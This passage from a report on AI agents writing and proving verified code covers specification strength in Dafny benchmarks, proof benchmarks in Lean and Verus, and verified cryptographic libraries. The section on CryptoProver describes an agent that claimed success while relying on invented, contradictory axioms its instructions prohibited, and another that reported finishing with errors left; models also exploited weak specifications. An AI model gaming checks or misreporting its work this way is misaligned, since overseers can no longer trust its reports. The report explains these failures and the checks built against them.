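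Dafny proved that the specification determines the output for 43% of the programs in DafnyBench, compared with 61% in CloverBench and 76% in Dafny-Synthesis, two smaller collections. The proving test and many of the Dafny vericoding tasks use DafnyBench's specifications, so many of those proofs may establish less about the output than one would expect. However, the 43% figure underestimates how many specifications determine the output, because Dafny may fail to prove that they do even when it is true.

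Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, found that the check misses 23% of the specifications that do fix the output. If it missed the same share in DafnyBench, the true figure would be about 56%. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows several for some input. They improved the check for strong specifications and added a way to prove that a specification is weak. Their tool, also called DafnyCert, produces a certificate for either verdict that anyone can recheck with Dafny.

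For a strong specification, the certificate calls the method twice on the same input and proves that the two outputs are equal. Dafny checks each call using only the method's postcondition, not its code, so this proof works only if the postcondition allows just one output for each input. For a weak specification, the certificate contains a second program that Dafny also accepts and an input on which the two programs give different outputs.

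One example is a method that counts how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. The postcondition requires only that the count is not negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the specification. *VeriEquivBench* had labelled this specification strong.

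DafnyCert finds the second program by making small changes to the original, keeping the versions that Dafny still accepts, and running them on up to 200 generated inputs. The most effective single change is to delete the whole body and return default values such as 0. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, it exposed 69%. Most of the weak specifications in that sample are therefore vacuous or close to it, rather than just missing a rare case.

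Silva and colleagues produced certificates for 3,910 methods, 91% of them automatically, and classified 3,323 (85%) as weak. That proportion is poor evidence about Dafny programs in general, because most of the methods come from *VeriEquivBench*, which includes weak specifications on purpose. The errors in the labels are more informative. Among files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. The labels recorded which step of an automatic process had produced each specification, and nobody had assessed how strong the specifications were.

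Neither measure shows whether a strong specification describes the right behaviour. A program that always returns 0, with a postcondition that requires 0, gets a perfect equivalence score. Zeng and colleagues saw models do something similar when they had to write both the specification and the code for newly invented problems. With four attempts per problem, GPT-5 got that perfect score on 2.65% of them, the best result of the three leading models tested, but often by solving a simpler problem than the one set. A weak specification can also be what the user wants. If a search may return any position of a value, its specification should allow several answers when the value occurs more than once.

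### Whether people can catch the mistakes

Supporters of vericoding can reply that someone always has to decide what the program should do, and that a short specification is easier to review than long code. The specification for the addition task is a few lines long, while a solution needs a loop or a recursive function and a proof. The reviewer can ignore the proof, and does not have to repeat the review when a model rewrites the program to make it faster.

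Careful readers can misjudge even short specifications. The human annotators of Dafny-Synthesis judged whether each specification captured its task, and the tasks are simple exercises with one method each. Of the 218 specifications that Silva and colleagues certified, 51 are weak, and the annotators had labelled 19 of those strong. About one in ten of the specifications the annotators approved allows more than one output. Some of the gaps may be harmless, but each comes with a second program that gives a different answer.

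Specifications written by experts are little better. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 in Dafny-Synthesis. An earlier review had already found five of them faulty, and the team reported problems with nine more specifications or programs. At least one of the nine looks like a false alarm. The team faulted the specification of a method that swaps the first and last elements of an array for not saying that the length stays the same, but the length of a Dafny array cannot change. The team managed to repair only eight of the 14. Sosso and colleagues later found arguable errors in half of the specifications in CLEVER, even though a second person had reviewed every one.

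Systems that experts spent years verifying have had similar gaps. IronFleet is a distributed system written in Dafny, in which several computers act as one reliable server. Its code ensured that a repeated request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Silva and colleagues report that other researchers removed this safeguard with a small patch, and Dafny still accepted the program. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

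These studies show that people miss errors in specifications. None of them asked the same reviewers to check equivalent programs, so the claim that specifications are easier to review than code is plausible but untested. It is less plausible for some tasks. For example, the specification for counting multiples in a range contains the formula that solves the problem, so reviewing it is much the same as reviewing the program.

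Zeng and colleagues propose translating the specification back into ordinary language to help users. In their test, Grok 4 wrote the translations and Claude judged them, approving 83%. Even a perfect translation might not help with LC0033, because "a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result" sounds just as convincing as the formula.

A weakness certificate takes less work to check. To see that the ladder specification is wrong, the reader only has to decide whether a ladder whose lowest rung is at height 463 needs no more rungs when each step can be at most 1. A strength certificate makes ordinary tests more informative. If a specification allows only one output for each input, every verified program must produce that output, so a wrong answer in a test means the specification is wrong. If the specification is weak, a verified program may pass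 every test only because that program happens to be correct. For LC0033, a model that sorted the list properly would have passed every test, and the mistake in the specification would have remained for the next model to exploit.

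## Whether success on short functions extends to real software

Solutions in the 2025 vericoding benchmark typically have fewer than 100 lines, and each task is independent of the others. An operating system or a cryptographic library contains hundreds or thousands of functions that rely on one another, and its developers keep changing them. In recent tests on such software, agents wrote most of the proofs when people supplied the code and its main specifications. Far fewer tests require an agent to write the code as well.

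### What changes in a larger program

In a large program, one proof depends on many others. A library for elliptic-curve cryptography, for example, might have a function that packs a point on the curve into 32 bytes. The function divides, and division uses multiplication, which works only while every machine word stays below a certain limit. If the postcondition of multiplication doesn't include that limit, the proof for division fails, even though both functions are correct. Somebody has to write internal specifications that are strong enough for the functions that rely on them and still provable.

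Other facts must hold at every step of the whole program. Suppose a system starts with x = 0 and y = 0, and each step adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. The value of x never drops below zero. But assuming only x ≥ 0 isn't enough to prove that x stays non-negative after the next step, because that assumption allows the state x = 0, y = −1, which the system never reaches. The proof needs the stronger statement that neither x nor y is negative. Such a statement, which every step preserves, is called an inductive invariant. In an operating system, the invariant may have to describe all of the memory, and every function that changes memory has to preserve it.

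Concurrency adds another difficulty because a proof has to cover every order in which the threads' steps can happen. Two threads may each run a correct function that adds 1 to a shared counter, but if both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one increment is lost. Real programs also call libraries that have no formal specification, so the author has to state what each library function does, and the verifier assumes that statement is true without checking it.

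### Proofs taken from existing projects

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *VeriSoftBench* from 500 theorems in 23 public Lean projects, including compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. They removed each proof and asked models for a new one. The theorem and the definitions stayed fixed, so the task is closer to proving existing code correct than to vericoding. On average, a theorem depends directly or indirectly on about 38 of its project's own definitions and lemmas, compared with three for a VERINA task.

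The general-purpose models wrote eight candidate proofs per theorem and had up to three rounds to repair each one that failed. In the curated condition, they received the relevant definitions and the lemmas from other files that the human proof used. In the full condition, they received the whole project, or as much of it as fit in their input, always including the relevant parts.

| Model | Curated | Full project |
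|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, trained on mathematics (no repair rounds) | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Finding the right lemmas is therefore only part of the difficulty, since the best model still failed on 59% of the theorems when it was given them. Longer chains of dependencies also made failure more likely. Gemini's success rate in the curated condition fell from 38.0% on theorems with a chain of at most three links to 21.1% on those with seven or more. Every rate in this breakdown is below the overall 41.0%, which is impossible if both describe the same results, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

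Neither condition included the lemmas from the theorem's own file. On a subset of 100 theorems, Gemini solved 41% in the full condition and 65% when it could also see the earlier lemmas in the same file. Harmonic's Aristotle solved 69% with those lemmas. Logical Intelligence claims 94% on VeriSoftBench, more than twice the best rate in the table, but the rates are comparable only if its system had no more help than the models in the table.

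Success rates are much higher on Rust systems. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 tasks from eight projects that people had already verified in Verus, including operating systems, storage systems and a memory allocator. Each task is to write the proof of one function or lemma, given a single file with all the code and definitions it needs, including about 500 lines of specification on average. There are almost no loops, so the loop invariants that dominate smaller benchmarks hardly matter. The human proofs instead use an average of 2.6 helper lemmas per task.

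The models worked either in an ordinary coding agent or in one the team had built for Verus, which stopped after 20 minutes or 20 proof steps.

| Model | Ordinary agent | Average cost per task | Agent built for Verus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.80 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.70 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.60 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | $13.70 | – |

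Memorization is unlikely to explain the top rate. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system that was not yet public when the experiments began. Models also completed 33 proofs that the human experts on an operating-system project had not finished.

These tasks include the statements of the helper lemmas, so people have already divided the problem into parts. The 460 tasks whose human proofs used lemmas also have a version without them. On that version, Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 92% to 87%, but its average cost rose to $52 per task. On the hardest project, a controller for the cluster-management system Kubernetes, it proved 41% of the tasks without lemmas, at an average of $96 per attempted task. Including failed attempts, each finished proof cost about $60 overall, but about $230 for the controller. On one controller task, the model spent more than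 $500 and stopped without finding a proof.

Yang and colleagues trace many of the controller failures to inductive invariants. Human experts often prove the property they want by proving a stronger one, as in the example with x and y, and the models struggle to find that stronger property. Sonnet 4.5 also had trouble with definitions that a project hides from other modules. It kept trying to look inside them when the available lemmas would have been enough.

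Opus 4.5 scored 31% on the Lean test and 87% on the Verus test. It had extra help in Lean, where it could see the lemmas from other files that the human proof had used. In Verus it could explore the code and run the verifier at any time, and Z3 filled in many of the steps. The subject matter also differs, so these results don't show how much each factor contributed to the gap.

Dalek Bench, introduced in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, contains 190 harder Lean tasks from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. Each task requires proofs of a main theorem and any helper theorems listed with it, and the attempt fails if any proof is missing. The median task has ten helpers and the largest has 179. On a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex solved three with plain repair rounds and five with access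 to Lean tools. An agent that splits proofs recursively had solved two, but its run was unfinished.

The all-or-nothing rule lowers the score considerably. If a model could prove any one theorem with probability $p$, independently of the others, it would complete a task with ten helpers with probability

$$p^{11},$$

which is only 31% when $p$ is 90%. But 41 of the 190 tasks have no helpers at all. If the sample has the same share, about six of its tasks require only one proof, and the best set-up solved five tasks in total. Many of the individual proofs must therefore have been too hard as well.

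### Half a day for a library that Signal uses

Three months after the thesis appeared, another team reported a proof of most of the same library, this time in Verus. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes the result as a verification of the Signal messenger's protocol that took half a day and cost less than $500, and says the same job had taken three people five months.

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, verified curve25519-dalek, a library Signal uses for calculations. Slides by Tegmark list verifying Signal's protocols, the rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages, among the next steps of a project called Signal Shot. The five-month effort also concerned the library. The project's web page, the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying*, lists 607 functions.

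The system, CryptoProver, runs a coding agent in a loop and checks its work after every round. It left the Rust code unchanged. People supplied:

- contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for the functions that outside programs call;
- definitions of the mathematical concepts involved;
- a trusted library of arithmetic facts, with 48 axioms;
- the list of modules to prove, in order.

The agent, running Claude Fable 5, wrote all the internal specifications and proofs, and Verus accepted the whole library. The run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Claude Opus 4.8 also succeeded, but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

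Sun and colleagues say that the 11.4 hours and the five months are not directly comparable. The five months are calendar time, and nobody recorded the hours worked. The agent also started with contracts, definitions and a trusted library that people had already prepared. The saving in human labour is probably large, but these figures do not measure it. The team had also developed its instructions and checks on this library, so an unfamiliar one might take longer.

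An earlier attempt shows why the checks were necessary. The team removed the proofs from the human version of the library, kept its specifications, and ran an early form of the system for 52 hours at a cost of $1,452. The agent reported success on 97.1% of the conditions to be proved. An audit then found that 11 of its proofs rested on axioms it had invented, and that five others had broken proofs elsewhere. One of the axioms stated, in effect, that any string of bytes $b$ is the compressed form of any point $P$:

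$$\forall P, b.\; \mathrm{compress}(P) = b.$$

Applying this to one point and two different strings makes the strings equal, a contradiction from which one can prove anything. The agent's instructions prohibited new axioms, but nothing enforced that rule. The system enforced only the rule against changing the specification, which held in all 451 rounds. With a fresh start, the same model found genuine proofs for corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

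The final system therefore rejects any round that adds an axiom, weakens a specification or breaks another module. Without this system, the agent running Fable 5 spent $1,117 on the main task and reported that it had finished, although seven errors remained. A user can check a short function for such tricks by hand, but checking a whole library has to be automated.

CryptoProver also took 15 minutes and $4.14 to verify an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before. People again wrote the specification, and the proof does not cover the versions that use special processor instructions.

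### New code in Microsoft's cryptographic library

Microsoft's SymCrypt library provides encryption for Windows, and its developers are gradually moving it from C to Rust. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified some of the library's existing Rust code and wrote new code for other algorithms, for a total of about 16,700 lines of Rust. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, test versions of Windows already use the verified code for SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist attacks by quantum computers.

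For ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, an agent wrote the Rust program using the published standard, SymCrypt's older C program and the Rust code for ML-KEM. Agents then wrote the proofs. This is the closest to vericoding on a realistic scale, although the agent had more to work from than a formal specification. The new program was written partly for speed, and it checks signatures 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the C version. Ho and colleagues don't claim it is ready for production.

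They estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust, or about $50,000 for all of the code at $3 a line. One component of ML-KEM initially took about six months to verify. By September 2026, an additional algorithm, including its specification and code, took about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review. The tools also improved during the project, so better models don't account for all of the time saved.

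The work also found faults in existing code. A reference program for FrodoKEM, another way of agreeing on keys, contains a function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers. It should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they differ. It collects the differing bits in a number d, subtracts 1, shifts the 32-bit result 8 places to the right and returns the lowest 8 bits. For d = 1 this gives 0, but for d = 257 it gives 256 / 2⁸ = 1 instead of 0, and the program can leak a value that depends on a secret. Shifting by 16 places fixes the fault, because d − 1 is always below 2¹⁶ when the lists differ. Tests in which the numbers differ only in their lowest eight bits would not reveal the fault.

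### Existing code, new code and models of code

The cases differ in who wrote the program and in what exactly the verifier checked.

| Case | Program | What the verifier checked |
|---|---|---|
| curve25519-dalek | existing, unchanged | the Rust source, in Verus |
| ChaCha20 | existing, unchanged | the Rust source, in Verus, for the general version only |
| SHA-3 and ML-KEM in SymCrypt | existing, with small fixes and simplifications | a Lean model generated from the Rust program |
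| ML-DSA for SymCrypt | new, written by an agent | a Lean model generated from the Rust program |

For SymCrypt, the tool Aeneas produces the Lean model, so users have to trust the translation. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this kind of mechanical translation, but Aeneas covers only part of Rust. It doesn't support concurrency, for example, and people have to model functions with unsupported features by hand. The Beneficial AI Foundation sometimes changes the Rust source in its own Lean project on curve25519-dalek so that Aeneas can translate it, and records the changes in a separate file. A proof of the changed source applies to the original only if the changes preserve its behaviour.

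All four cases are cryptography, which suits verification unusually well. Official standards define the right output, often with step-by-step pseudocode that people can copy into Lean almost line by line. Besides the main theorems, people have to compare only about 2,800 lines of SymCrypt specifications with the standards and processor manuals. A hospital's booking system has no such standard, and its owners may disagree about what it should do.

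Models' success with proofs extends beyond cryptography to the operating and storage system tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench. But human experts had already written those systems with verification in mind, specified every function and completed a proof of nearly every task. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can turn the goal of a whole project into suitable specifications for its functions. CryptoProver did this for part of a library, but people had written the higher-level contracts. No case here shows an agent designing a large concurrent system, specifying its parts and proving the result.

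### The cost of a proof and its upkeep

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the usual reference point for verification by hand. An anonymous web page, *digest software and proof*, gives 165,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. SymCrypt has about 11 lines of theorems and proofs per line of Rust. The two are hard to compare because Rust's ownership rules make much of the reasoning about memory unnecessary. Even with agents, a verified program evidently needs a great deal of proof, but people no longer have to write most of it.

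According to the same page, seL4 now has about a million lines of proof, all of which need upkeep. In both Verus and the SymCrypt proofs, a function's contract separates its proof from the proofs of the functions that call it, so a programmer who makes a function faster without changing its contract has to redo only that function's proof. Changing the contract may also break the callers' proofs. A new version of the verifier can break a proof even when the program hasn't changed, because it handles some step differently.

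Ho and colleagues report that agents took over much of this repair work while SymCrypt and the tools were changing, but they give no success rate or cost for repairs. VeriSoftBench, VeruSAGE-Bench and Dalek Bench don't test this skill because each uses fixed versions of its projects. Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will pay tens or hundreds of dollars to reverify a function after every edit. At $52 per proof, reproving one difficult function after each of 20 edits would cost about $1,000, though an agent that starts from the old proof may cost much less.

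Proofs by models can also be needlessly long. On the VeruSAGE-Bench tasks that Sonnet 4.5 solved, its median proof had 24 lines and the median human proof had 9. In one example, Verus still accepted the proof after 16 consecutive lines were deleted. But CryptoProver used about half as many lines of proof as the human version of curve25519-dalek. Sun and colleagues leave open whether their proofs will remain maintainable as the library changes.

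Slow maintenance can discourage changes to verified software. Inc. Russia reports that Apple is cautious about updating a cryptographic library it has verified because the audits take so long.

### Faults in verified software

Will Wilson, head of the software-testing company Antithesis, says his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Inc. Russia reports this without describing the faults. They may have been in parts the proofs did not cover, or in behaviour the specification left open, as with the weak specifications in the vericoding benchmarks. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is plausible.

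Correct cryptographic operations provide little security if the code that combines them is faulty, as a dispute about another library, hpke-rs, illustrates. The library combines basic operations such as encryption and hashing into a complete method for sending encrypted messages, and it can take those operations from libcrux, a library with verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) says that hpke-rs could reuse values that must never repeat, and that it failed to protect old messages if a key leaked later. It also says that the developer first rejected its fixes and then adopted them. This is one side's account, and it does not show that any proof was wrong.

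Ho and colleagues extended their proofs to this kind of code by building and verifying their own version of the same method on top of their verified operations. Their results also show that testing and review remain useful. One fault they found made SHA-3's companion function return wrong bytes when a program requested output in pieces of certain lengths. SymCrypt's developers found the same fault independently by comparing implementations. Outside auditors also independently found a false assertion in the ML-KEM code.

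Their proofs also do not cover how long the code takes to run. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in timing, even if every output is correct, so the SymCrypt team still tests the compiled programs for such leaks.
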